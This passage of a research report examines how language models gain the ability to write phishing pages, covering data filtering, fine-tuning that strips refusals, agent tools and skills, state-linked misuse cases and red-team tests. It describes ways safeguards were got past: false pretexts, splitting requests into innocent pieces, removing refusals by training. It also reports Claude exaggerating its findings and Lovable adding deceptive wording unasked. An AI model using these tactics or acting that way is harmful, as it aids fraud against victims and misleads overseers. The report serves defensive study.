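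If web programming works in a similar way, many tutorials and ordinary forms each contribute a little to a model's fake bank page, and tracing the page to its sources would not lead to a phishing kit. This is only an analogy, because the maths problems were about arithmetic, slopes and simple equations.

It also depends on the scores being right, and they may not be. The formula assumes that training has reached the lowest possible loss, but developers normally stop before then. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested the method by training small models on a full corpus and again on a version with certain sentences removed, such as every sentence linking Warsaw to Poland. Where only the model trained on the full corpus had learned something, they checked whether influence scores pointed to the removed sentences.

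On average they did, but individual results were uneven. For one point of grammar, up to 86% of the ten highest-scoring sentences came from the removed set, but for facts the best result was 35%. In one experiment on facts, two thirds of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connected. With one grammatical pattern, a keyword search found the removed sentences every time, while the best influence method had a 30% success rate.

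### Comparing checkpoints and retraining

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Anyone with a series of checkpoints can give each one the same task, such as writing a working login form, and see when the skill appears. A skill present at the end of pretraining did not come from post-training. Linking the skill to particular documents is harder, because a model may start to succeed at a task only after many documents have each contributed a little.

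*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) studied the timing of interventions during pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi removed the documents with the most medical content from a corpus, then used some of them at regular intervals during pretraining to make the model worse at predicting medical text. They started this at the beginning of training, after 20% or after 60%. Restoring the medical knowledge took more fine-tuning when they started later. In a model with 521 million parameters, however, starting at the beginning kept about 85% of the benefit and did less damage to general knowledge and biology.

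One explanation they offer is that, early in training, a model does not yet represent medicine separately from other subjects, so an attack on one harms the others. The same difficulty could arise with phishing pages and ordinary web pages, and it might last much longer, since they have much more in common than medicine and other subjects do.

The most convincing test is to retrain the model without the suspect data. If the new model can still write phishing pages, the missing data were not necessary. The obstacle is the amount of computing required. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used influence functions to pick out sentences that help a model learn grammar, then retrained the model without them to see whether its grammar got worse. The retraining alone took about 5,700 hours of GPU time (GPUs are the processors used for training), and a single training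 run for a commercial model takes vastly more.

### Filtering experiments on other hazards

Some groups have nevertheless retrained fairly large models, mainly to find out whether removing dangerous text beforehand makes them safer. In 2025, EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* tried to stop a model from learning about biological weapons. The team screened more than 400 million documents, first with a blocklist of about 6,000 terms. Documents with two or more of the terms went on to a machine-learning classifier, and the rest, around 90%, passed. The screening added less than 1% to the computing needed.

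According to *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, the team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. Filtering lowered scores on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology to close to random guessing, with little harm to performance on ordinary biology. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) describe the result as ten times more robust to hostile fine-tuning than safeguards added after training.

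Anthropic got a more modest result from filtering out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to remove harmful documents and pretrained models on the rest. On a test of harmful knowledge, this cut the models' advantage over random guessing by 33% while preserving their useful abilities. Presumably the classifier missed some documents, or the models pieced together some of the knowledge from harmless ones.

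Each project either used models much smaller than today's commercial ones or did not give a size that would allow a comparison. Filtering may work better in larger models, however. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites Rathi and Radford's finding that, in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, filtering reduced the unwanted knowledge more as model size increased.

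A filtered model can still learn the missing subject later. In the *DETER* experiments, Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned a filtered model of about a billion parameters on medical papers. It needed only about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. A filtered model whose medical knowledge they had also suppressed during pretraining needed about 20 times as much. Predicting the text of a medical paper is easier than answering medical questions, so recovering the full ability would probably take more text.

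None of these experiments removed hacking or phishing material. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) did address cyber skills, but with a different method. The researchers inserted a special marker before sentences about practical hacking and continued training an existing model, to try to tie the dangerous knowledge to the marker. Their cyber data included 849 documents from the hazardous set, 4,173 from a set to be retained, and general text from Wikipedia. Wikipedia had been enough in their biology experiments, but they added the retained documents for cyber because harmless security knowledge is closer to the hazardous kind, and the model would otherwise tend to refuse legitimate questions.

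### Why phishing code is harder to filter

Filtering works best when the dangerous knowledge is in documents that a classifier can recognise and that the model needs in order to learn it. Much of the technical literature on biological weapons meets both conditions. Sindlinger and colleagues set similar conditions for their experiments. The examples of what they were studying had to be separable from the rest of the corpus, and the model had to learn it from those examples, not from combinations of others.

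A basic phishing page meets neither condition. It imitates the real page, so a classifier strict enough to catch a good copy would also remove the original. Even if a filter caught every phishing page, the model could still learn about forms from shops, logos from company websites, and storing submitted text from any tutorial on contact forms.

Sindlinger and colleagues cite an experiment in which other researchers removed every example of a rare English construction, as in "a beautiful five days", from a training corpus. The model still learned to handle the construction from related ones. In their own experiment, Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences that supported particular facts. The share of those facts that the model got right fell by less than four percentage points, from a starting level of only about 20%.

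A model trained without phishing kits would very likely still write convincing login pages. Removing enough web code from the training data to prevent this would make the model nearly useless to web developers, who are among the main customers for code-writing models.

The more specialised parts of a kit are a better target for filtering, because there are fewer innocent examples of software that relays a victim's one-time code to a real bank or keeps track of stolen sign-in tokens. Removing such code from the training data might make a model slower or less reliable at writing these parts. It probably wouldn't stop a model that is good at programming, because relays, scheduled jobs and token storage all have legitimate uses, and companies publish documentation for their sign-in systems so that developers can connect to them. Testing these predictions would require a filtering experiment on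 phishing code.

### Evidence against an origin in training

The evidence against training as the source would be clearest if a released model could not write a working login page, even when nothing made it refuse, but an altered copy or a set of agent tools could. This is already hard to believe for basic pages, because in the 2023 experiment by Roy and colleagues, ChatGPT built working imitations of well-known sites in response to ordinary requests. The experiment shows that the released product had the ability, but not whether the ability came from pretraining or post-training.

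Phishing code may also come from the prompt. Someone can paste an old phishing kit into a chatbot and ask for a new logo. The model then needs only enough skill to edit the code, and most of the page comes from whoever wrote the kit. The finished page could look the same as one the model wrote from scratch, so an investigator would need the conversation to tell the difference.

Dates can also help trace where a page's design came from. If a bank redesigned its login page in June and a model whose training data ended in January reproduces the new design exactly, the design must have come from a screenshot, a web search or the user. The model could still have learned the general skill of building pages in training.

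A filtering experiment could also count against the argument about ordinary web code without counting against training as the source. Suppose a model trained without phishing kits built real login pages as well as a model trained with them, but did much worse at fake ones. That would mean the kits had taught the second model something important. Researchers would have to make sure the first model was failing at the task rather than refusing it.

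### Why outsiders can seldom trace a closed model

Most of these methods require things that only the developer has.

| Method | Training data needed | Access to the model needed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for matching text | All of it | Its output only | Building a searchable index |
| Influence functions | A large sample | Its weights | Calculating gradients for every document in the sample |
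| Comparing checkpoints | None to date a skill; the order of the data to explain it | Copies from several stages of training | Running the same tests on each copy |
| Retraining without suspect data | All of it | The training method | Training the model again |

Customers of a closed model can see only its answers. Open-weight models can be downloaded, but Lozhkov and colleagues point out that the developers of models such as Code Llama and DeepSeekCoder released the weights without the training data. With such a model, a researcher could calculate the gradient for a phishing page but would have no training documents to compare it with. Some training data may also consist of another model's answers, so even a perfect search could trace the code only to a second closed model.

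Computing power is a further barrier. Ruis and colleagues report that ranking all the pretraining data for one question takes about as much computation as pretraining itself, so they used a sample. Academics can run the full set of tests on open projects such as OLMo and StarCoder2, but the results may not hold for a commercial model trained on different data.

Outsiders studying closed models mostly have to rely on experiments like *Scam2Prompt*, in which researchers send requests and draw conclusions from the answers. The developers could do much more. Anthropic has already filtered a corpus and pretrained a model on the rest, and filtering out phishing kits in the same way would show how much they contribute to a model's ability to write phishing code.

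## What changes in a model's abilities after release

People can change what a model does after its developer has finished training it. Some alter the model so that it stops refusing requests. Others leave the model unchanged but connect it to software that tests its code, or include reference material in their requests. Any of these changes can make the model more likely to produce a phishing page, but only some make it better at writing one.

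### Willingness and ability

A simple formula separates the two:

**Chance of a working phishing page = chance that the model complies × chance that its code works if it does**

The numbers in this table are invented.

| Version of the model | Complies | Code works | Working page |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| Refusals removed | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Refusals removed, agent tools added | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

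The rise from 0.06 to 0.57 comes entirely from the model's greater willingness to write the code, since the code is no better than before. The rise from 0.57 to 0.86 comes from new practical ability. With agent tools, the model can open the page in a browser, find a button that doesn't work and fix it.

The tools add less when the model refuses more requests. If someone gave the same tools to the released model, the chance would rise only from 0.06 to 0.09, because the model would still refuse nine out of ten requests.

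The formula describes a single attempt, but offenders can make many. If attempts were independent, ten attempts with the released model would produce at least one working page 46% of the time. The true figure would probably be lower, since a model that has refused a request is likely to refuse it again.

Compliance also depends on what the offender asks for. A model might refuse to copy a named bank's login page but build one for a hotel. It may already comply with almost every request for the parts of a kit that look like any other website, in which case removing its refusals would make almost no difference for those parts.

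### Training that removes refusals

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues recount in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) that, by 2023, researchers had shown that further training could undo a model's refusals, sometimes even when the training data was harmless. They then measured both halves of the formula, using questions about hacking rather than phishing pages.

To measure willingness, they asked models 516 questions seeking help with cyberattacks and counted how often the models complied. To measure ability, they used multiple-choice security questions that sound harmless, so models rarely refuse them. They treated the option a model rated most probable as its answer, so a refusal could not hide what the model had learned. The table gives their results for four sizes of Llama, before and after training meant to remove refusals.

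| Parameters | Compliance | Accuracy | Compliance × accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.03 → 0.60 | 0.36 → 0.35 | 0.01 → 0.21 |
| 8 billion | 0.01 → 0.80 | 0.46 → 0.44 | under 0.01 → 0.35 |
| 70 billion | 0.12 → 0.82 | 0.57 → 0.56 | 0.07 → 0.46 |
| 405 billion | 0.05 → 0.87 | 0.62 → 0.62 | 0.03 → 0.54 |

The training made every model much more likely to comply with requests but barely changed its accuracy. The largest model had the highest combined score because it started with the most knowledge. The smallest model's accuracy is not far above the 0.25 expected from guessing, so its combined score of 0.21 overstates its ability.

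Multiple-choice questions can miss other damage, however. On harmless trivia questions that required written answers, the retrained Llama models typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower than the originals. The loss was smaller in larger models. The 405-billion-parameter model fell from 0.97 to 0.92, and the smallest fell from 0.80 to 0.58. A different method, which edits the weights directly without further training, left quality about the same. Neither test involved writing code, but the trivia results suggest that an uncensored model could produce a worse phishing page than the model it came from.

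OpenAI tested willingness and skill separately in 2025, before it released the weights of gpt-oss. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, simulated an attacker with expert staff and a seven-figure computing budget. They first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which reduced refusals to nearly zero. The model kept its scores on general tests.

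Wallace and colleagues then tried to make the model better at hacking by training it on 264 challenges from hacking competitions, in which contestants break into a prepared system to find a hidden piece of text. They also gave it a command line and a web browser. Its scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error. Other methods of drawing out more skill added at most four percentage points. Repeated attempts helped only slowly, and the researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve three quarters of them.

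The researchers had expected only modest gains from further training, because OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively before release. The model had never refused the hacking tests, so removing its refusals could not improve its results on them. Most of its failures came from managing its time badly, making mistakes with its tools and giving up on promising approaches, which had little to do with hacking. The experiment covers one model from 2025, and writing a fake login page is much easier than the tasks it tested. Still, it suggests that when a developer has already trained a model extensively, further training can effectively change what the model is willing to do but adds little skill.

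Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) reports that users of criminal forums talk about training their own unrestricted models, but few seem to manage it. They estimate that training one costs $5,000 to $50,000 and takes three months to a year. One seller of hacking tools called running a model locally "more of a burden than something productive". Forums are a skewed sample, though, because the most capable offenders leave fewer traces there.

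### Refusals weakened by accident

Refusals can also weaken when nobody intends it. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained eight chat models on harmless data, such as general instructions, programming exercises and maths problems. In 84 of the 138 resulting versions, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least ten percentage points. Among the seven main models, this happened in 15 of the 21 versions trained on programming exercises. A company that adapts a model for its web developers could end up with one that is also more likely to comply with requests for phishing code.

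This could be because the models no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or because they still do but refuse less often. To find out which, Cao and colleagues fitted each original model with a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input. They then applied the probe unchanged to the new versions.

At the end of the request, the probe separated harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. But just before the answer began, harmful requests looked more like harmless ones in the versions with weakened refusals, and the probe typically missed 39% of them. The likely explanation is that the distinction was still present inside the model but had less effect on the answer. This isn't certain, because a probe shows what information a model carries, not whether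 the model uses it.

Experiments have produced conflicting results about which harmless training data weaken a model's refusals. Cao and colleagues found that maths word problems weakened refusals in only one of their models and left those of Llama-3.1-8B intact. *RefusalGuard* (2026), a paper proposing a way to protect refusals during training, reports that training on the same problems substantially weakened refusals in the same Llama model. Differences in the training method may explain this. Either way, anyone who adapts a model needs to retest its refusals, whatever data they used.

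### What tools and supplied text can add

Agent tools improve a model's work mainly through feedback, without changing its weights. The model writes code, the tool runs it and returns the result, and the model uses any error message to write a better version.

Text supplied with a request, such as a manual, can change what a model writes, because the model's output depends on everything in the conversation so far. Developers now package such material in files called skills, which contain written procedures and sometimes templates, scripts or examples. Anyone can reuse a skill or give it to a different model.

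The fairest way to measure either kind of help is to run the same model on the same tasks with and without it. Anthropic and Carnegie Mellon University did this in 2025 with a toolkit that turns a model's plan of attack into exact commands. They tested six models on ten simulated company networks of 25 to 50 machines. With the toolkit, the models fully compromised five networks and partly compromised four. Without it, no model completed an attack, and only one stole a single file.

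This is a very large effect, but the conditions favoured it. The researchers had designed some of the tools with these networks in mind, and nobody was defending the networks. The result also seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that little could improve gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues suggest this may be because their own set-up was fairly simple, and note that more elaborate software had helped models in other studies.

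*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of skills on 18 combinations of model and agent software, using 87 tasks from eight fields. Skills written by experts raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. The gain was 18.9 percentage points in cybersecurity and 11.6 in software engineering, where models already have more relevant training. The average gain on an ordinary mix of tasks would probably be smaller, because the researchers had rejected proposed tasks on which the skills made no measurable difference.

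In *SWE-Skills-Bench*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that skills gave almost no benefit in everyday programming. They wrote ten tasks for each of 98 publicly available skills and ran every task with and without the skill. With skills, the average share of checks that the code passed rose from 76.6% to 76.9%. Only four skills helped reliably, and two made results worse. The most useful skill, which raised the score by 17.7 points, told agents to use a software library that they often left out. The most harmful one led agents to follow its templates even when the task required something else.

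The two studies are consistent if skills help mostly when a model lacks a procedure. A basic phishing page resembles the everyday programming tasks in Han and colleagues' study, so instructions would probably add little. They might add more to an unfamiliar job, such as connecting to a particular company's sign-in system. The gain could still be small, because one of the four helpful skills covered a common tool for building websites and most skills outside those four made no difference.

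Text supplied to a model can also give it some of another model's ability. In *Learning by Doing* (2026), researchers turned the successful work of a strong model, Claude Opus 5.5, into written skills and gave them to weaker models. On 97 banking tasks, the weaker models' success rates ranged from 13.1% to 46.4% without the skills and from 21.6% to 52.8% with them. Opus's rate was 57.2%. Only four of the eight comparisons were statistically significant.

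This resembles distillation, except that a text file carries the ability and the weaker model's weights stay the same. If a phisher gave a free model some notes from a stronger one, the resulting page would depend partly on a model that wrote none of its code. The quality of the notes matters a great deal. When Li and colleagues had agents write skills for themselves before starting a task, the agents did 8 to 12 percentage points worse than with no skills.

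The text given to a model may also contain its user's expertise. Check Point Research describes VoidLink, a Linux malware framework that one developer built with a commercial coding agent. The developer knew a lot about security and had the agent work from detailed plans, coding standards and tests. The agent produced more than 88,000 lines of code in under a week. Forum users who just ask a chatbot for malware get much cruder results, but they also tend to know less about security, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the planning from that of the developer's expertise.

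### Two hacking cases

Two public cases show hackers adding to a model's abilities in these ways. Neither is a phishing case.

In the first case, Google Threat Intelligence Group saw hackers experimenting with a library of more than 85,000 past vulnerabilities. A Chinese platform that rewards people for reporting security flaws had collected them between 2010 and 2016, and someone had packaged them as a skill for Claude Code. The examples are meant to help the model examine code as an experienced researcher would, and to find logic errors it might otherwise miss. Google does not report how much the library helped. Some of the cases may already have been in the model's training data. If so, the library would have focused the model on relevant information more than it added anything new.

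The other case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. It built a framework around Claude Code that divided each attack into small technical jobs, assigned them to several Claude agents, tracked progress and combined the results. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next step.

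Most of the hacking programs were standard open-source ones, and the group's own programming mainly connected them to Claude. This arrangement made Claude more capable. It also made Claude more willing to help, because each small job looked legitimate by itself and the operators pretended to be security testers. Claude still often exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported stolen passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

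Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, compared GTG-1002 with other offenders whom Anthropic had banned. They gave the group the maximum risk score of 100. It had used Claude for 30 hacking techniques, compared with 16 for the median offender, but several low-risk offenders had used it for more than 30. Guru and colleagues thought GTG-1002 stood out for how it organised the work.

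That is plausible, but the score is weak evidence for it, because Anthropic designed the scale and part of the score reflects how much the model contributed. No one ran the same attacks without the framework, so the operators' own skill may explain some of their success.

The closest phishing parallel is GTG-20006, the Russian group that stole mail through device-code phishing. Its phishing workflows ran on Claude Code skills. Another set of agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malware and revised it if they had. By September 2026, Anthropic had found GTG-1002's way of working among every type of attacker it investigated, from state groups to individuals. But Anthropic selected its most notable cases for publication, so they cannot show how common the practice is among ordinary phishers.

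### Training or after release?

The evidence suggests that models learn to build a basic fake login page during training before release. ChatGPT could already build such pages in 2023, and Han and colleagues' results suggest that giving a model instructions adds very little to its everyday programming. Altering a model after release mainly affects whether it agrees to write the page, and an offender who makes the request sound innocent may not need to alter it.

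A model that writes the specialised parts of a phishing kit, such as software that relays one-time codes or keeps track of stolen sign-in tokens, gets its general programming skill from training. Documentation or examples sent with the request could supply details that the model lacks, as expert-written skills did for the cybersecurity tasks in *SkillsBench*. This is an inference from other kinds of work, because none of these experiments tested phishing software. A direct test would use a model with and without its refusals, add agent tools to each version, and record separately whether the model complied and whether its code worked.

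Additions to a model after release matter most for running a whole campaign. A model that only produces text cannot register a web address, send thousands of emails or renew a stolen token overnight. It needs software to carry out and track those actions, and both GTG-1002 and GTG-20006 relied on such software.

The software still depends on what the model learned in training. In *SkillsBench*, the model with the lowest starting score (16.0%) also gained the least from skills (4.1 percentage points). Developers train models to use tools and often supply the tools too, as Anthropic does with Claude Code, so an ability that appears after release may not have come from the offender.

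A newer model can also succeed without special tools that earlier models needed. In 2025, models needed the special toolkit to attack the simulated networks. According to an Anthropic post quoted in Schneier on Security's *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 later succeeded on a minority of them with only standard, freely available tools. Before releasing the model, Anthropic had assigned a small team to improve its skill at finding security flaws. The team concentrated on work useful to defenders and avoided training the model to write malware. It is unclear whether the team's work caused the improvement.

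## Misuse through chatbots, coding agents and website builders

The simplest way to get phishing code from a language model is to open an ordinary account and ask. A chatbot returns code that the user has to save, test and put online, but a coding agent can do some of that work. A website builder writes the code and publishes the finished site, so its user may never look at any code.

How well the company running the product can stop this depends largely on whether it can tell a phisher's request from a web developer's.

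### GTG-30006 and its free accounts

GTG-30006, the Iranian operator who built fake login pages with Claude, used only free accounts. Anthropic traced the work to 16 organisations (customer accounts that can have several members), each with only one member.

The operator targeted people inside Iran. Some pages offered tools for getting around internet censorship, and others used the name of an invented Persian news brand. The operator designed the pages to show malicious content only to visitors with Iranian IP addresses. Claude also helped make fake password prompts for Excel and Windows, and a fake login page for the antivirus product ESET that sent the victim's password to the operator through Telegram.

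The pages were part of a larger set of surveillance tools. The operator used Claude to build Windows spyware that recorded what people typed while they had Telegram open, and to write scripts for copying Microsoft 365 mailboxes. Anthropic saw the operator writing and testing these tools, but not running live attacks with Claude, and it reports no victims.

Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. But the operator also split projects into pieces that looked like ordinary web development and spread them over later, smaller sessions. Anthropic says its safeguards were less consistent against this tactic, but does not give a refusal rate for the pieces or the number of requests of either kind.

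The missing figures matter more than the published nine-in-ten refusal rate. If someone makes 10 openly malicious requests and 90 that look ordinary, a model that refuses nine of the first group and none of the second still answers 91 of the 100. GTG-30006 may have got much less help than that, but the refusal rate alone can't rule out help on that scale.

Other cases in the same report, besides GTG-34007, showed such gaps. In one of several Chinese surveillance cases, Claude refused a request but complied after further prompting. In another, it complied over many sessions and no safeguard intervened.

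### Why a request for a login form reveals so little

A bank's web developer and a phisher targeting its customers can need the same login form. The differences are mostly outside the code, in who controls the web address, who receives the passwords, and what the visitor was told before clicking the link. A model has this information only if the user provides it, and the user may lie.

A request is evidence of bad intent only to the extent that phishers make it more often than other people do. Asking for a copy of a named bank's login page is more suspicious than asking for a generic login form, but the bank's own designers might make the same request, as might a company that trains employees to recognise phishing.

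In 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group found that a group linked to China had claimed to be taking part in a hacking competition when it asked Gemini for help, including help with phishing. Google noted that the questions would have been harmless if a real contestant had asked them.

Phishers are also rare among the people who ask for login forms, so even a good filter can block far more legitimate requests than phishing requests. In a hypothetical example, a provider receives a million requests for login forms, 100 of them from phishers. Its filter blocks 90 of the phishers' requests and 1% of the others, which is about 10,000 legitimate requests.

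| Who asked | Requests | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Phishers | 100 | 90 |
| Everyone else | 999,900 | 9,999 |

More than 99% of the blocked requests came from innocent users. The filter would have to wrongly block only about one in 11,000 legitimate requests to block as many phishers as innocent users.

A provider can learn more from an account's whole history. Many websites have a login form, forward form entries to a messaging service or show different content in different countries, but a project that does all three under the name of an antivirus company deserves a closer look. The provider may then have to link several accounts to one person, as Anthropic did with GTG-30006.

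Offenders can also give themselves away by using a hosted model for programming. TEMP.Zagros, an Iranian state-backed group that relies on phishing emails, asked Gemini for help with a script for controlling infected computers. The script contained the web address of the group's control server and its encryption key. Google Threat Intelligence Group used what it learned to disrupt the wider campaign.

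### Website builders

Lovable builds websites from descriptions in everyday language. In 2025, free users could make up to five requests a day, and Lovable hosted their sites at no charge. The security company Proofpoint had detected tens of thousands of malicious Lovable web addresses in emails each month since February 2025, according to its report *Cybercriminals Abuse AI Website Creation App For Phishing*.

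Those addresses do not all represent phishing pages written by AI. The Lovable sites played different roles in the three campaigns below.

| Campaign | Messages | What the Lovable site did |
|---|---|---|
| Fake file-sharing notices, February 2025 | Hundreds of thousands | Asked visitors to solve a sum, then sent them to a fake Microsoft page |
| Imitation of the delivery company UPS, June 2025 | Nearly 3,500 | Collected personal details, card numbers and text-message codes |
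| Imitation of the cryptocurrency service Aave, June 2025 | Nearly 10,000 | Imitated Aave, then sent visitors to another fake site |

The file-sharing campaign was by far the largest and affected more than 5,000 organisations. It stole passwords with Tycoon, an existing phishing service that relays logins to the real site. Lovable supplied only the page that led victims to Tycoon, and a beginner could have written that page by hand.

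The UPS campaign is a better example of a website builder producing the phishing code itself, because the Lovable site collected the stolen details and sent them to Telegram. The site came from a public project that any Lovable user could copy and adapt. An offender could change the branding and the Telegram details with a short request, so whoever ran the campaign may have contributed very little.

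Proofpoint's researchers tried Lovable themselves and made working phishing sites, including the code that runs on the server, with one or two requests. Lovable did not refuse, and it added its own deceptive wording to encourage visitors to respond.

When Proofpoint reported its findings, Lovable matched them to a group of phishing sites its own staff had already found. Lovable took down hundreds of domains that week and removed the UPS project. The company said that in July 2025 it had started checking requests as users typed them and scanning published projects daily. It also planned measures to identify fraudulent accounts. Proofpoint's test appears to have taken place before the July changes, so it cannot show how well those changes work.

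Okta found similar abuse of v0, a website builder made by the hosting company Vercel. Bordjiba and De la Hoz (2025), in *Okta observes v0 AI tool used to build phishing sites*, describe copies of sign-in pages from several brands, including an Okta customer. They reproduced the method. In Axios' *Hackers abuse generative AI tool to create phishing sites in 30 seconds* (2025), an Okta executive said it was the first time the company had seen criminals use generative AI to build the phishing site as well as the lure. Okta had no evidence that the sites had captured anyone's password.

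Vercel blocked access to the pages that Okta had identified and worked with Okta on ways for outsiders to report other pages. These measures could not stop people from using copies of v0, which Okta found on the code-sharing site GitHub.

Such misuse continued in late 2026. *Hackers used Hugging Face’s AI site builder to create fake Microsoft login* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the security company Aikido found 42 phishing pages on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and small web apps. The pages imitated Microsoft, PayPal and 26 other brands. DeepSite, an AI site builder on Hugging Face, produced 29 of them. The other 13 used the same hosting but did not come from DeepSite, so an investigator can't tell from a page's address alone how it was made.

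Other companies' services have had the same problem. Gen Digital, a consumer security company, found imitations of cryptocurrency exchanges on sites hosted by Webflow and Replit. *Corporate phishing technique uses popular AI web development platform* (Davison, 2026) reports that attackers targeted corporate users through Tencent's EdgeOne Pages, a service for creating and hosting web applications. Kaspersky, the security company that discovered this, had earlier described attacks that used applications generated by Bubble.

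### What hosting adds to the code

Someone who gets a phishing page from a chatbot still has to find a server and a web address for it. This is easy for an experienced criminal, but a beginner may never manage it. A website builder can write the page and then put it online within seconds.

Attackers also benefit from the host's reputation. *Reputation Radar #22* (2026), from the security company Reput.io, describes attackers using AI and developer sites as "free hosting with a good name". An email filter can block a newly registered address with little risk, but blocking everything on a popular hosting service also blocks the service's legitimate customers.

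On the phishing sites that Bordjiba and De la Hoz examined, Vercel hosted the copied company logos as well as the pages. Phishers sometimes keep everything on one trusted service because security software may notice a page that loads files from a known malicious server.

Trend Micro reported a rise in fake CAPTCHA pages on AI development platforms. A person who passes the test continues to a fake login page, but an automated security scanner may reach only the test. The familiar security check may also make visitors less suspicious.

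Hosting also has a disadvantage for the phisher, because the company that built the page can take it down. A chatbot provider can close an account, but it cannot delete a page the user has already copied to another server. Lovable can inspect the finished site as well as the request, and see where the site sends the information people type.

### Tests of how readily models help

In a 2023 experiment by Roy and colleagues, ChatGPT built working fake sites without a jailbreak, which showed that early safeguards could miss phishing code entirely. Tests in 2025 compared several products and measured more of their behavior.

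Guardio Labs' *VibeScamming* (2025) compares ChatGPT, Claude and Lovable. Researchers from the security company opened free accounts and posed as a beginner who wanted to send text messages leading to a fake Microsoft login page. They followed the same script for each product, with separate branches for refusals and successful answers. After an opening stage, the script tested five parts of the operation: the page's appearance, avoiding detection, hosting, collecting passwords and writing the messages.

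The researchers gave each answer points for how useful it would be to a scammer. They converted the total, which could reach 380, to a scale from 0 (most helpful to scammers) to 10 (most resistant). The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, lists the final scores.

| Product | Help in the opening stage (out of 50) | Help with hosting (out of 20) | Final resistance (out of 10) |
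|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 25 | 4 | 8 |
| Claude | 25 | 11 | 4.3 |
| Lovable | 50 | 19 | 1.8 |

ChatGPT and Claude refused the first request, then supplied code after the tester gave a false explanation. Lovable complied at once, and its imitation of Microsoft's page was already online. At first it refused to send text messages or store the collected passwords, but later in the test it stored the passwords and, without being asked, built a control panel for viewing them.

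The final scores combine a model's willingness to help with its programming skill. ChatGPT's first page had no working submit button, so it was less useful to a scammer even though the model had complied. A model that never refused but programmed badly could therefore look fairly safe on this scale. Guardio describes only one path through the script for each product. It also sells protection against scams, so it has an interest in alarming results. Its account of what each product did is more useful than the exact scores.

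In 2025, Reuters reporters asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek to write phishing emails aimed at older people (Reuters, republished in Carrier Management, 2025). Most of the chatbots refused when the request made the fraud obvious, but all six produced deceptive emails after some coaxing or a simple false explanation.

The chatbots' answers were inconsistent. Grok refused a request, then complied with the same request a few minutes later in a new conversation. Gemini refused one journalist and helped another with a similar request on the same day. A single refusal or success is therefore weak evidence of how a model usually responds.

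These tests were mainly of lures. Reuters came closest to testing phishing code when it asked the chatbots how to run a whole campaign. Grok, Meta AI, ChatGPT and DeepSeek all gave detailed advice, which included linking the emails to fake websites, but this is much less useful to an attacker than a working site.

In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) tested models more systematically. Heiding, a researcher at Harvard, had worked with Reuters on its investigation. He and Lermen wrote 40 requests in four groups of ten. One group openly asked for phishing emails, one left out any sign of a criminal purpose, and two used common kinds of jailbreak. They sent all 40 requests to each of six models through the companies' APIs and collected 240 answers. They used another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify whether each answer supplied phishing material.

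Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 were the least likely to help. The other four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, each complied with at least seven of the ten requests in one or more groups. If the ten were a random sample of similar requests, the 95% confidence interval for a 70% compliance rate would run from about 40% to 89%. The real uncertainty is greater because a model wrote many of the requests as variations on a few human-written ones.

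Compliance was not always a clear failure, either. One of the requests with no stated purpose was for a message in which a grandchild in trouble asks a grandparent for money. Scammers use that story, but some grandchildren really do need money. A model that refused every such request would annoy many honest users.

The test results seem to conflict for some products. Reuters easily got phishing emails from GPT-5, which was one of the two most resistant models in Heiding and Lermen's experiment. The reporters used the ChatGPT app and could ask again after a refusal, whereas Heiding and Lermen judged the answer to each request separately. Claude did much worse in Guardio's test than in Heiding and Lermen's, but Guardio tested it months earlier and mostly asked for code. The results depend heavily on the version, the task and the tester's persistence.

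All these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and the major companies have since released newer ones. The refusal rate for GTG-30006 is more recent, because Anthropic disrupted the activity in its report between December 2025 and August 2026, but the rate is based on one operator's requests. The hacking operations in that report used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking activity on Fable or Mythos, its more powerful models, and says Mythos has safeguards that greatly limit such use. Phishers may also have had little reason to use a more powerful model to make a login page.

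### Filters, bans and verified customers

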